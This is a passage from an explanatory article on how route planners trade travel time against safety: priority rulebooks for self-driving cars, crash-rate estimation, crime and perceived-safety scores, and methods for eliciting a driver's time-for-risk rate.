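A penalty above 4.25 minutes would keep everyone off D on this trip, but it would fail on a trip where the legal detour takes 15 minutes longer and is no safer. A finite penalty works on every trip only if it exceeds the most that any driver could gain from breaking the rule.

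A ban has no such problem, but a program that bans the turn will find no route if roadworks close A, B and C. That may be acceptable for a person planning a trip at home, who can relax a condition and try again. A self-driving car already on the road has to do something, even if every option breaks a rule.

A strict priority order avoids both problems. The program first compares how badly each route breaks the law, and compares their costs only if they tie. When at least one legal route exists, this has the same effect as a ban. When none exists, the program picks the route that breaks the law least. The three approaches give these results:

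| Treatment of the turn | Driver with w = 1.25 | Any driver if A, B and C are closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A or C | no route |
| Penalty of 4 minutes | D | D |
| Legality ranked above cost | A or C | D |

The same idea works with any number of levels. *A Receding Horizon Multi-Objective Planner for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Urban Waterways* (2020) describes a route planner for boats that first minimises the most important cost, then minimises the next one without making the first any worse, and so on. Personal weights can still apply within a level. In the table, the driver's w affects only the choice between legal routes.

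### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the company nuTonomy, presents a general form of priority order for self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, zero or more, that measures how badly the outcome violates the rule. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car was above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by how much it exceeded that speed. A rule that only distinguished "broken" from "not broken" would give the car no reason to slow down again once it had sped up to avoid something worse.

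A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking. One rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or they can be incomparable, meaning the rulebook doesn't specify their relative importance. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If all the rules are incomparable, this is the ordinary Pareto comparison. If they form a single ranking, it is a strict priority order.

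In one example, an obstacle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. The rules on staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles rank between these two, but are not ranked against each other. This rulebook excludes stopping but leaves open whether the car squeezes past or crosses the boundary. If the designers then rank clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary, and with the opposite ranking it squeezes past.

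Censi and colleagues prove that adding a ranking in this way never reverses a preference that the rulebook already contained. The same is true of adding a new rule at the very bottom, or of merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. A driver's weights on time and comfort could therefore form one merged rule, below the rules that no driver may change. (The paper would leave the most important rankings to national regulation.)

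The cars used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in around a dozen priority groups.

### Giving up a lot to gain a little

A strict order can sacrifice any amount of a lower concern for a tiny improvement in a higher one. Suppose another legal route, E, takes 22 minutes and has 2.1 points of risk. A program that ranks risk above time would still choose C, which takes 30 minutes and has 2 points. The driver would spend eight more minutes to avoid a tenth of a point of risk. That is a rate of 80 minutes per point, when even the cautious driver would give up only three minutes per point.

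Censi and colleagues tested a more serious case, in which a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and the expected impact speed is lower. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

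Defenders of strict priority orders can argue that some concerns should never be traded for others. Few people would want a car to injure someone because enough passengers would save enough time. However, strict orders work better for rules that most options obey completely than for attributes on which all options differ. Many routes have no illegal turns, so a program that ranks legality first can often compare their times. But hardly any two routes have exactly the same crash risk, so a program that ranks risk first would almost never consider time.

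Designers can also stop counting improvements beyond a certain point. In a later test, Censi and colleagues penalize a path for being close to an obstacle only within a set distance. All paths beyond that distance fully satisfy the clearance rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. If a route planner treated any risk below 3 points as zero, C and E would tie on risk, and the planner would choose E because it is faster.

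Another solution is to treat near-ties as ties. *Towards drivers' safety with multi-criteria car navigation systems* (Solé, Sammarco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets drivers rank attributes such as crime, accidents and travel time. For each attribute in turn, the program keeps the best route and every other route within a tolerance of it. The tolerance starts at a fifth of the gap between the best and worst routes on the list, and if several routes are left at the end, the program starts again with a smaller one. For A, B, C and E, the initial tolerance is 1.6 points of risk, so the program would keep C and E and then choose E because it takes less time.

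Solé and colleagues tested this on 3,170 routes between 600 pairs of points in London. A priority order that put travel time first chose routes that took about 1% longer than the fastest on average, but had less crime and more greenery nearby. An order that put crime first did about as well on crime as choosing the route with the least crime, and better on everything else. The program only chose from lists of routes produced by a commercial mapping service, none of them more than 20% longer than the fastest. Choosing from a list lets the program apply a complicated rule with little computation, but it cannot find a good route that is missing from the list.

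Tolerances have a disadvantage too, because they can make a ranking circular. Suppose a program picks the safer of two routes, or the faster one if their risks differ by no more than 1.5 points. If three routes take 20, 25 and 30 minutes and have 4, 3 and 2 points of risk, the program ranks the 20-minute route above the 25-minute one and the 25-minute route above the 30-minute one, but the 30-minute route above the 20-minute one. Strict rulebooks cannot produce such a loop. A program can avoid it by comparing every route with the safest one on the list, and it then chooses the 25-minute route. But if the 30-minute route closes, the program switches to the 20-minute one, even though the driver was not going to take the closed route. The tolerance in the London tests also depends on the worst route on the list, so adding a very dangerous route would make the program less strict about risk.

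Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues instead use tolerances in rulebooks to save computing time. In their method, one outcome can stand in for another if, on every rule, its violation is at most a chosen percentage higher, or if it makes up for a larger violation by doing well enough on a higher-ranked rule. Their program returns a small set of outcomes that includes a stand-in for every best one, and they report that it runs more than a hundred times faster than existing methods. With a tolerance of 100%, an outcome with a violation of 1.9 on the most important rule could stand in for one with a violation of 1. This may be acceptable if the rule concerns comfort, but not if it concerns the speed of a collision.

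### Preferences about the whole trip

A weighted sum treats a trip as the total of its parts, but people also have preferences about the trip as a whole, such as arriving before a deadline. Two extra minutes on a road may be harmless on one route but cause a late arrival on another, so the road can't be given a fixed penalty for lateness.

Some drivers dislike unpredictable travel times. Suppose the travel time on one stretch of road has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) of 3 minutes, and the time on the next stretch has one of 4 minutes. The standard deviation for both together is 5 minutes if the delays are independent, but 7 if the same traffic jam always slows down both stretches. A planner therefore cannot assign each stretch its own share of unpredictability without knowing the rest of the route. It can add up the variances, which are the squares of the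 standard deviations, only if the delays are independent.

Other drivers care mainly about the worst moment. A weighted sum treats six junctions with one point of risk each the same as a single frightening junction with six points. The trip planner by Liu and colleagues tracks the highest value along a trip as well as the sum, so a user can set a limit on the highest value. This limit is much easier to apply than a limit on the total, because each junction passes or fails on its own. A program can remove the junctions that fail and then run Dijkstra's algorithm as usual.

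Sums also ignore the order of events. A trip with 20 minutes of driving and 30 minutes on a train has the same weighted sum whichever comes first, so no weight could replace the rule about the car left at home. Liu and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic. Its formulas combine facts about a trip's current state, such as the mode of transport or the time cycled so far, with terms such as "always" and "eventually".

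A user, Alice, wants to cycle for 20 to 30 minutes on her way from Palo Alto to San Francisco. The formula requires her cycling time to eventually reach 1,200 seconds and always stay at or below 1,800. The planner can drop a partial trip as soon as it exceeds the upper bound, but it cannot reject one for too little cycling while she could still cycle later in the trip. It must also track routes to the same corner separately if their cycling times differ, which makes the search larger. The planner found a trip that takes 1 hour 49 minutes, including 26 minutes of cycling, and costs 7.25 dollars.

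An earlier paper on the same planner, *On Extensibility and Personalizability of Multi-Modal Trip Planning* (Liu, Fritz and Klenk, 2018), shows how strongly constraints can affect the result. Three users without a car travel from San Jose airport to a pier in San Francisco. One, who values an hour at 30 dollars, gets a trip of 2 hours 7 minutes for 18.94 dollars. Another has the same value of time but insists on cycling for one to two hours, and gets a slower and more expensive trip of 2 hours 57 minutes for 29.17 dollars. The third values an hour at 500 dollars but has a budget of 50 dollars, and gets a trip of 1 hour 48 minutes for 49.91 dollars. At his value of time, almost any taxi fare that saved a few minutes would have been worth paying, so his spending depended mainly on the limit and hardly at all on the weight.

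## How is the safety of a route turned into a number?

The usual method for drivers is to estimate how many crashes a vehicle can expect on each road segment and add up the estimates. Each estimate is based on past crashes and the amount of traffic. But most roads have too few crashes for a reliable estimate. "Safety" also covers dangers that are missing from crash records.

A weight on safety has no effect until the segments have safety values. If every road on the map had a risk of zero, a driver who would give up three minutes per point of risk would get the same route as one who would give up half a minute. (A weight on civility in a social media feed does nothing either until someone rates the posts for civility.)

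People also mean different things by a safe route. Some drivers worry about crashes and others about robbery, while a woman walking home at night may worry about harassment. Hayes, Wang and Djahel (2020), in *Personalized Road Networks Routing with Road Safety Consideration*, suggest that inexperienced drivers may want to avoid motorways and difficult junctions. These concerns require different data and can conflict. In the London tests by Solé and colleagues, the routes with the least crime had about 60% more crash casualties than the routes with the fewest accidents.

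### Estimating crash risk

A driver needs to know the risk of driving along a road once. The number of past crashes doesn't show this, because a road may have many crashes simply because many people use it. Skaug and Nojoumian (2026), in *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, therefore divide the crashes on a segment by the total distance that all vehicles drove on it:

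crash rate = crashes / (length × vehicles per day × days).

Here are two invented roads, each one kilometre long, over ten years:

| | Quiet road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 200,000 (about 55 a day) | 40 million (about 11,000 a day) |
| Crashes | 1 | 20 |
| Crashes per million vehicle-kilometres | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average rate on similar roads | 1 | 0.6 |
| Adjusted rate | 1.67 | 0.50 |

By the plain crash rate, the quiet road is ten times as dangerous as the busy one, but that result depends on a single crash on the quiet road. Without it, the quiet road's rate would be zero and it would look like the safest road on the map. One more crash on the busy road would only raise its rate from 0.5 to 0.525.

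The adjusted rates in the last row come from a method called empirical Bayes, which is standard in American highway safety work. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains how it combines a road's own crashes with the number one would expect on a similar road with the same traffic:

estimate = s × expected + (1 − s) × observed, with s = 1 / (1 + expected / φ).

φ is larger when roads of the same type are more alike, and in this example it is 1. Similar roads with the quiet road's traffic would average 0.2 crashes, so s is 0.83 and the estimate is 0.33 crashes, or 1.67 per million vehicle-kilometres. The expected number for the busy road is 24, so s is 0.04 and the estimate stays close to the 20 crashes that happened. The quiet road's one crash doubles its adjusted rate from 0.83 to 1.67, but moves its plain rate from the best on the map to one of the worst.

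Real data show the same problem. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* applies a more elaborate version of the method to 2.9 million crashes in Ohio. The plain rates varied 4 to 23 times as much on the roads with the least traffic as on those with the most, and most of that variation was noise. Quiet roads did have higher rates on average, though, with 5.9 crashes per million vehicle-miles on local roads and 1.6 on interstate highways. One reason is that doubling the traffic raised crashes by only about 40% to 62%, so each vehicle on a busy road faces less risk.

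Drivers also care how bad a crash is. Skaug and Nojoumian weight crashes by official cost estimates, from 11,900 dollars for a crash without injuries to 11.3 million dollars for a fatal one. The quiet road's cost is about 56 dollars per vehicle-kilometre if its single crash was fatal, and 6 cents if nobody was hurt. Weighting by severity is reasonable, but it makes the figures for quiet roads depend even more on chance, so it is more important to pull them towards an average. Skaug and Nojoumian recommended this adjustment but had not yet made it.

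The records contain errors too. Skaug and Nojoumian cite a review in which almost 27% of police crash reports had the wrong location, and a Wisconsin study in which 65% of the injuries police recorded as serious turned out to be less severe. Traffic counts existed for only 30% of Ohio's road segments, so Skaug and Nojoumian trained a model to predict the rest. By one measure, its average error was 12% on interstates but 81% on township roads. If a road has half the predicted traffic, its true crash rate is twice the calculated one.

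### Safety scores in three routing systems

Hayes and colleagues built a phone app for drivers in central Manchester, where users divide 100 points among distance, time and safety. The app gives each road a penalty, which is a weighted sum of its distance, time and accident ratio. The accident ratio is the number of accidents on the road in the last 12 months, divided by the number on the worst road in the area. The app also divides distance and time by their highest values, so all three are between 0 and 1.

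This score ignores traffic. In an average year, the busy road in the table would have 2 crashes and the quiet one 0.1, so the app would score the busy road as 20 times more dangerous, although its adjusted rate per vehicle is less than a third of the quiet road's. The score also depends on where the map ends. If the area grew to include a road with twice as many accidents as the current worst one, every other road's accident ratio would halve, and the same safety setting would have half the effect.

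Hayes and colleagues tried various weights on three trips and got different routes. On one trip, the slowest route took 71% longer than the quickest. However, they did not report how many accidents had happened along each route, so the tests don't show whether the weights make routes safer. The app doesn't display a safety level either, so users cannot see any safety they gain by taking a slower route. Five people rated its usability at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with a typical score of 68. The two testers under 30 gave above-average scores and the three over 50 gave below-average ones, although Hayes and colleagues expect older drivers to be among those who want safer routes.

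*MODyPer* (Rollo and Po, 2025) describes a planner for pedestrians and cyclists that uses no crash data. It sorts roads into five classes, from separate paths for walking or cycling to roads where cars drive faster than 50 km/h. This avoids the problem that crashes are rare, and the information is available wherever OpenStreetMap records the type of road. But the classes only rank the roads, so they don't show how many extra metres on a class 2 road it is worth riding to avoid 100 metres on a class 4 road.

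MODyPer also considers distance, green space and, where data exist, air pollution. It generates 1,000 possible routes, keeps the Pareto-optimal ones and picks the one closest to the user's weights, so it can select routes that no weighted sum would choose. For 50 pairs of points in Modena, the most balanced walking or cycling routes were on average 20% longer than the shortest ones and had 12% more green space. Rollo and Po did not measure injuries, and they leave tests with real users to future work. Generating the candidate routes took about 40 seconds and selecting the Pareto-optimal ones took another minute, which is a long wait for someone who needs a route immediately.

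Skaug and Nojoumian measured how much longer lower-risk routes take. They added risk scores to GraphHopper, the open-source routing engine, and planned 56 common commutes in Ohio. The typical (median) commute had 10.8% less risk and took 21 seconds longer. The averages were higher, at 22.5% and 142 seconds, because a few commutes improved a lot. At least a quarter of the commutes did not improve.

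The risk score is a road's rank among roads of the same type, from 0 to 1, so these percentages don't mean that drivers would have 10.8% fewer crashes. About 95% of the segments on the map had no score of their own and received the median for their type, which was 0.56 for motorways and 0.48 for residential streets. The program divides a road's speed by a factor that grows with risk, so a minute on a typical motorway counted as 2.3 minutes and a minute on a typical residential street as 1.9. The program therefore penalised motorways more, although interstates in the same state had just over a quarter of the crash rate of local roads.

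The program also averages a route's risk over its length. Suppose a 5-kilometre route scores 0.6 and a 10-kilometre route scores 0.5. The longer route's average is 17% lower, but if the score measured crashes per kilometre, a driver would face two thirds more risk on it. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* proposes replacing the ranks with estimated crash rates, which would fix the comparison between road types. The program would still have to add up the risk, instead of averaging it, to compare routes of different lengths correctly.

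Two other studies give a rough idea of the trade-off between travel time and crash risk. In Athens, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) used near-misses between vehicles to predict crashes, according to UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*. Research2Reality's *If it would only take a few more minutes* reports that the safest routes were 22% safer than the fastest ones and took 11% longer. Texas A&M University (2022) compared routes between five metropolitan areas and found that saving 8% of the travel time could raise crash risk by 23%. Compared with the faster route, the safer one would have about 19% less risk and take about 9% longer, which is close to the Athens result. Both studies compare estimated risks rather than crash counts among drivers who followed the advice.

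### Hard braking and crash alerts

Hard braking is much more common than crashing, so it can provide data on roads with few or no recorded crashes. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared crash records from California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's software for cars. They found that 18 times as many road segments had hard braking as had crashes, even though the braking data covered one month and the crash data about ten years.

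Roads with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states, after accounting for the type of road, the number of lanes and other features. Taking the published coefficients at face value, a road with twice as much hard braking had a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. A planner that used Virginia's figure in California would greatly exaggerate the differences in risk between roads. Hard braking may therefore be better for identifying the worst places than for setting an exact number of minutes per unit of risk. One such place is a stretch of Californian freeway where vehicles enter and leave within about 100 metres. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking on the state's freeways.

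Google Maps prefers routes with less hard braking only when arrival times are nearly equal. In 2021, Google forecast that this preference could prevent 100 million hard-braking events a year.

Waze, which Google owns, introduced crash-history alerts in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Google's *Crash history alerts arrive to the Waze map* says the alerts are based on past crashes, drivers' reports and features of the road, such as its usual traffic and elevation. To limit distraction, Waze doesn't show them on roads a driver uses regularly. If a route has several crash-prone roads, Waze warns only about the most critical ones, according to Google's *Get alerts on roads with a history of crashes*. Government Technology reports that the alert doesn't specify whether the crashes involved pedestrians, cyclists or other cars. Drivers can slow down when they see the alert, but it doesn't tell them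 how much safer another route would have been.

### Crime and perceived danger

For crime, Solé and colleagues used 2018 police data for London. They added up the severity weights of all crimes within 100 metres of a route, such as 1,098 for a violent crime, 438 for a burglary, 250 for a drug offence and 86 for a theft from a person.

This total has the same weakness as a count of crashes, because it doesn't account for how many people were there. A crowded shopping street can have many thefts and still be fairly safe for each visitor. The total also includes crimes that hardly threaten someone driving past, such as burglary. The conflict between avoiding crime and avoiding crashes shrinks if the planner takes both into account. One method that Solé and colleagues tested scored all the attributes together. Its routes had 12% more crime than the least-crime routes, but they took only 3% longer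 than the fastest ones and had fewer accidents.

Recorded crime is an even poorer guide to where people feel safe. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* points out that harassment and violence against women often go unreported, and that a planner based on police records treats a street without reports as safe, however it feels to walk there. The paper instead estimates perceived safety from 654,115 street images of Manchester and Huddersfield. A model describes each image in words, and a second program uses the description to rate the place as low, neutral or high risk. Anyone can read the description to see what the rating is based on.

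The program's ratings agreed only weakly with those of local people. The researchers collected 3,669 local ratings of 494 images and found a correlation of 0.262, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Since people also disagreed with each other, the highest correlation any program could have reached was about 0.74. The program had learned from just 49 images with fear-of-crime ratings. Using a version that scored 44% better on the standard test did not improve the agreement with local people.

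On walks of 3 to 6 kilometres, the planner typically increased the length of low-risk street by 12.8% for a detour of 2.7%. That seems like a good trade, though it relies on the program's own rating of which streets are low-risk. Perceived safety also depends on the walker, which a single number per street cannot represent. *When Shortest Isn't Safest* (2026), about routes for older pedestrians, recommends asking whether the person will be walking alone, because company changes what feels safe.

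### The dispute over avoiding neighbourhoods

In January 2012, Microsoft received a US patent on planning routes for pedestrians, which included using crime statistics to keep people out of areas with a lot of violent crime. The patent did not mention race, but journalists called this the "avoid ghetto" feature, and critics argued that it would steer people away from poor and Black neighbourhoods. SketchFactor, an app launched in New York in 2014, let users report places that felt "sketchy". Critics called it racist because a report could reflect a user's prejudice instead of any danger.

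The clearest case for warnings comes from Brazil. In 2015, a couple using Waze near Rio de Janeiro ended up in a favela controlled by a gang, where gunmen shot at their car and killed the woman. Waze introduced warnings about high-crime areas in Rio the following year. Residents usually know which roads to avoid at night, but visitors don't, and it seems wrong to withhold information that could save their lives. People who fear harassment or violence already change their routes or stay at home. Better information could let them go out more often by showing that some places they avoid are safe.

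One objection is that crime records depend partly on where the police look. Victims usually report burglaries, but drug offences mostly enter the records when officers stop or search someone. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. The recorded offences were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. In the London score, one drug offence counts almost three times as much as a theft from a person, so more police searches in a district could make it look more dangerous even if nothing else changed.

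The other objection is that warnings can harm the people who live in the district. If an app directs people around it, shops may lose customers and the streets may empty, which could make them less safe. Residents cannot avoid their own street, and a warning about the whole district presents them all as a threat. Diverted drivers also bring traffic and crash risk to other streets.

Neither side has strong evidence about the effects of the warnings. The London and Manchester studies measured the scores of routes, not whether travellers became victims less often or what happened to the districts they avoided. There is better evidence that police records exaggerate some dangers and miss others, which weakens the case for general neighbourhood scores. This is a weaker objection to specific warnings, such as one about recent armed robberies of drivers on a particular road at night. Victims are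 more likely to report such crimes, the danger applies to the person receiving the warning, and the warning can end when the robberies stop.

### How errors in the data change the route

The cautious driver from the earlier examples would give up three minutes to avoid one point of risk. Suppose one point is one crash per million trips and this driver can take the quiet road in the table in 2 minutes or a 3-kilometre detour on the busy road in 6 minutes. The detour has about 1.5 points of risk, which count as 4.5 minutes and bring its total to 10.5 minutes.

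| Estimate for the quiet road | Risk | Cost of the quiet road | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rate with one crash | 5 | 17 | detour |
| Plain rate if the crash had not happened | 0 | 2 | quiet road |
| Adjusted rate with one crash | 1.67 | 7 | quiet road |

The driver's weight is correct in all three rows, but with plain crash rates, a single crash in ten years is enough to change the route. The hurried driver, who would give up only half a minute per point, gets the quiet road in every case. A one-point error counts as half a minute for the hurried driver and three minutes for the cautious driver, so bad safety data do the most harm to the people who care most about safety.

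Even errors that cancel out on average lead to routes that are riskier than they look, because the planner favours roads whose risk it underestimates. Suppose two routes take equally long and both have 3 points of risk, but the data show either 2 or 4 points for each, with equal probability. The planner picks the route with the lower figure. In three out of four cases at least one route shows 2 points, so the chosen route shows 2.5 points on average, although the driver faces 3. The gap grows as the planner compares more routes, and a high weight on safety can lead it to choose roads whose dangers are missing from the records.

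## How can people state how much time they would give up for safety?

People can state this tradeoff most reliably by choosing between concrete routes, such as a 20-minute route and a safer one that takes 30 minutes. A program can then use their choices to calculate how many extra minutes they would accept to reduce risk by one point. A slider marked "safety: 70%" takes less effort, but the same setting can select different routes for reasons unrelated to the user. Answers also depend on the trip and the wording of the question, so a program should treat the result as a rough range.

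### Why "safety: 70%" is ambiguous

As the earlier example with seconds showed, the effect of a percentage depends on the units. Suppose a planner takes "safety: 70%" to mean a weight of 0.7 on risk and 0.3 on time, and starts measuring risk in units of ten points. Route A (20 minutes, 10 points of risk) then has 1 unit, B (26 minutes, 6.5 points) has 0.65 and C (30 minutes, 2 points) has 0.2, and the best route changes:

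| Unit of risk | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 13.0 | 12.35 | 10.4 | C |
| Ten points | 6.7 | 8.26 | 9.14 | A |

With the smaller unit, the slider means 2.33 minutes per point of risk. With the larger one, it means 0.23 minutes per point.

Dividing each attribute by its highest value, as the app by Hayes and colleagues does, solves the problem of differing units but makes the result depend on which options are being compared. PreGo, a planner that Hendawi, Rustum and colleagues describe in *Smart Personalized Routing For Smart Cities*, has the same weakness. A user enters percentages, such as 80% for travel time and 20% for risk. The program divides each attribute by its current maximum among the competing routes, multiplies the results by the percentages and selects the route with the lowest total.

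For A, B and C, the maximums are 30 minutes and 10 points of risk. The totals are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.84, so A wins with the lowest total. Suppose a fourth route takes 60 minutes and has 9 points of risk. Nobody would take it, because C is both faster and safer, but adding it raises the maximum time to 60 minutes. The totals for A, B and C become 0.47, 0.48 and 0.44, so C wins. With the same 20% weight on risk, avoiding one point of risk is now worth 1.5 minutes instead of 0.75.

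PreGo makes such comparisons at junctions during the search, so the rate can change within one request. It also measures risk in an unusual way, dividing the accidents and crimes on each segment by the segment's length and then adding up the results. Splitting a road into two equal segments on the map therefore doubles its calculated risk. Hendawi and colleagues tested the program's speed and memory use, partly with synthetic data, so their tests don't show whether users got the routes they wanted.

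### Direct questions and swing weighting

A planner can avoid percentages by asking about a specific trade. It could show the driver route A and ask how long a route with 2 points of risk could take before the driver would prefer A. If the driver answers 32 minutes, they would give up 12 minutes to avoid 8 points, so w is 1.5 minutes per point.

Another question of the same kind can show whether the rate is constant. The earlier driver who preferred B has a rate that drops from two minutes per point to half a minute once the risk is down to 6.5 points. That driver would accept 27 minutes for a route with 6.5 points and 29.25 minutes for a route with 2 points. The first answer implies a rate of 2 minutes per point and the second implies about 1.16, so no single w fits both answers.

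Swing weighting comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which studies how to score options that differ in several ways. It asks about changes from the worst value to the best, and for the three routes it works like this:

1. The driver imagines a route with the worst value of each attribute, which is 30 minutes and 10 points of risk.
2. The driver decides which improvement matters more, cutting the time to 20 minutes or cutting the risk to 2 points. The more important one gets a rating of 100. Suppose it is the risk.
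3. The driver rates the other improvement in comparison, for example at 80.
4. The program divides each rating by the size of the change. Risk gets 100 / 8 = 12.5 per point and time gets 80 / 10 = 8 per minute, so w is 12.5 / 8, or about 1.56 minutes per point.

The program should save the weight w, 1.56, rather than the ratings. If the routes on the next trip had between 6 and 10 points of risk, the safest route would reduce risk by only half as much, so the driver should rate that improvement at 50. A program that reused the old 100 would double w by mistake. The method also relies on the driver paying attention to the numbers. Someone who feels that safety always comes first might rate the improvement at 100 whether it is eight points or half a point.

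### Choice experiments and the logit model

In a choice experiment, people repeatedly pick one of several described options. The researcher uses these choices to calculate the rate at which people trade time for safety, without asking them for it. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022), in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, write that comparisons in the literature favour this method over asking people directly what they would pay, mainly because it reduces several kinds of bias.

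People don't always make the same choice, so the analysis needs a model of how likely each choice is. The usual one is the logit model. It gives each route a value

V = −(a × time + b × risk),

where a and b measure how strongly a minute and a point of risk put people off. The probability of choosing A over C is then

exp(V of A) / (exp(V of A) + exp(V of C)).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, A has a value of −10 and C has −7.2, so the probability of choosing C is 94%. The remaining 6% accounts for everything the model leaves out, such as the driver's mood or a dislike of a particular road. A computer finds the a and b that make the recorded choices most probable.

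The trade-off rate follows from the case where two routes are equally attractive. If one route takes more minutes but has fewer points of risk, their values are equal when

a × extra minutes = b × points avoided.

Dividing both sides by a and by the points avoided shows that w, the extra minutes people would accept per point avoided, equals b / a. In the example, w is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 minutes per point. Doubling both coefficients would leave w the same but make the choices more predictable, so the size of the coefficients shows how consistently people choose.

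### What drivers and cyclists would give up

Rizzi and Ortúzar (2003), in *Stated preference in the valuation of interurban road safety*, asked 342 Chilean drivers to choose between routes that differed in travel time, toll and risk. The survey concerned Route 68, a road of about 120 kilometres between Santiago and Valparaíso. Each driver made nine choices, which *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework* (Rizzi and Ortúzar, 2003) describes in more detail. One choice was between a route that took 1 hour 30 minutes, with 12 fatal accidents a year and a toll of 7 dollars, and a route that took 2 hours, with 20 fatal accidents a year and a toll of 5 dollars.

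The coefficients were −0.0391 for each minute and −0.1027 for each fatal accident per year, so the drivers would have given up about 2.6 minutes on average for one fewer fatal accident per year. With the toll included, the model predicts that 78% of them would choose the faster, safer and more expensive route on that card.

Dividing by the coefficient for the toll turns both into money. The value of time was 6.24 dollars an hour, and each driver would have paid 28 cents per trip for one fewer fatal accident. About 3.7 million vehicles used the road each year and a fatal accident killed 1.66 people on average, so these payments add up to roughly 612,000 dollars for each death avoided. Economists call this figure the value of risk reduction, or the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not an amount that anyone would accept in exchange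 for dying.

Schoeters and colleagues ran a much larger study with 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Each person made eight choices between two 50-kilometre motorway trips that differed in cost, travel time, deaths and serious injuries. From these choices, the team estimated the value of time at 16.1 euros an hour and the value of a statistical life at 6.2 million euros. They valued avoiding a serious injury at 950,000 euros, about a seventh of the value for a death.

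The ratio of the two values gives a rate in minutes. The table also includes two other Chilean surveys of similar design that Rizzi and Ortúzar analysed:

| Survey | People | Minutes given up to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, Chile | more than 300 | 3.6 |
| Route 68, Chile | 342 | 5.9 |
| Route 5, Chile | 94 | 9.8 |
| Motorways, four European countries | 8,002 | 23 |

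A planner that used one of these rates as a default could therefore be wrong by a factor of six elsewhere. Rizzi and Ortúzar attribute the differences within Chile to how dangerous each road was. Route 5 was the most dangerous and the city streets were the safest, and economic theory predicts that people will pay more to reduce a risk that is already high. This cannot explain the European figure, because those motorways are among the safest roads.

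It may not fully explain the difference between the two Chilean highways either. The cards showed the number of fatal accidents per year but not the number of vehicles. Route 5 had about 56% more traffic than Route 68, so one accident there meant less risk for each driver. Yet drivers on Route 5 would have given up 2.2 minutes per accident, not much less than the 2.6 minutes on Route 68. Perhaps they were willing to give up more time for the same reduction in risk, as Rizzi and Ortúzar conclude, or perhaps they reacted to the number on the card without thinking about traffic.

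*Perceived traffic safety's impact on cycling route choice with street-level images* (Ito, Terra and colleagues, 2026) estimates this trade-off from cyclists' choices between routes in Rotterdam that differed in travel time, the number of traffic lights and photographs of the street. Participants saw no safety score, but a computer vision model later scored the photographs from −2 (very unsafe) to +2 (very safe). On average, cyclists accepted 64 more seconds of travel for each unit of perceived safety, or just over four minutes for the whole scale. Older and recreational cyclists put more weight on safety, while commuters put more on speed.

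A weight applies only to the attribute people had in mind when they answered, so a planner could not combine those 64 seconds with crash data. Places that feel safe are not always the ones with few crashes. Ito and colleagues cite a review of 54 road safety measures in which 25 had opposite effects on actual and perceived safety.

All these figures are averages, but a personal planner needs one person's rate. When Rizzi and Ortúzar let the coefficients vary between drivers, the model fitted much better, and the spread of the accident coefficient was larger than its average. Some people in such studies decide by one attribute alone. A driver who picks the safer route nine times out of nine may have a strict priority order, or may just have a w above every rate in the questions.

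### Choosing the question that narrows w most

Nine questions are acceptable in a paid survey but annoying in an app. A program can ask fewer by choosing each question according to the answers so far. Suppose it considers six values of w equally likely: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 6 minutes per point. It can ask about any two of the three routes:

| Question | Rate at which the answer changes | Values of w on each side |
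|---|---|---|
| B or C | 0.89 | 2 and 4 |
| A or C | 1.25 | 3 and 3 |
| A or B | 1.71 | 4 and 2 |

The best question is whether the driver would choose A or C, because either answer rules out half of the values. If the driver chooses C, the values 1.5, 3 and 6 remain. The program could then invent two routes, one with 20 minutes and 6 points of risk and the other with 30 minutes and 2 points. A driver would choose the slower route only if avoiding a point of risk were worth at least 2.5 minutes, so the answer separates 1.5 from 3 and 6. If w could be anything from 0 to 5, five well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range of about 0.16.

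But this assumes that people always choose consistently. With the logit model and the earlier a of 0.2, a driver whose w is 1.5 would choose C only 60% of the time, and one whose w is 1 would choose it 40% of the time. After one choice of C, the program should therefore raise the probability that w is above 1.25 from 50% to 76%, not to 100%. A question near the driver's own rate divides the possible values well, but it is also the hardest to answer reliably.

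Some questions are useful even though their answers don't help estimate w. One of the eight choices that Schoeters and colleagues offered included a clearly better route, to identify people who were answering irrationally. An app could occasionally include such a question too.

The program can also stop asking questions once a more precise value of w wouldn't change which route the person should choose. If the only options are A, B and C, it only needs to determine whether w is above or below 1.25. More questions would help with later trips, though a program can also estimate w from the routes a person takes.

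### Is there a stable weight to report?

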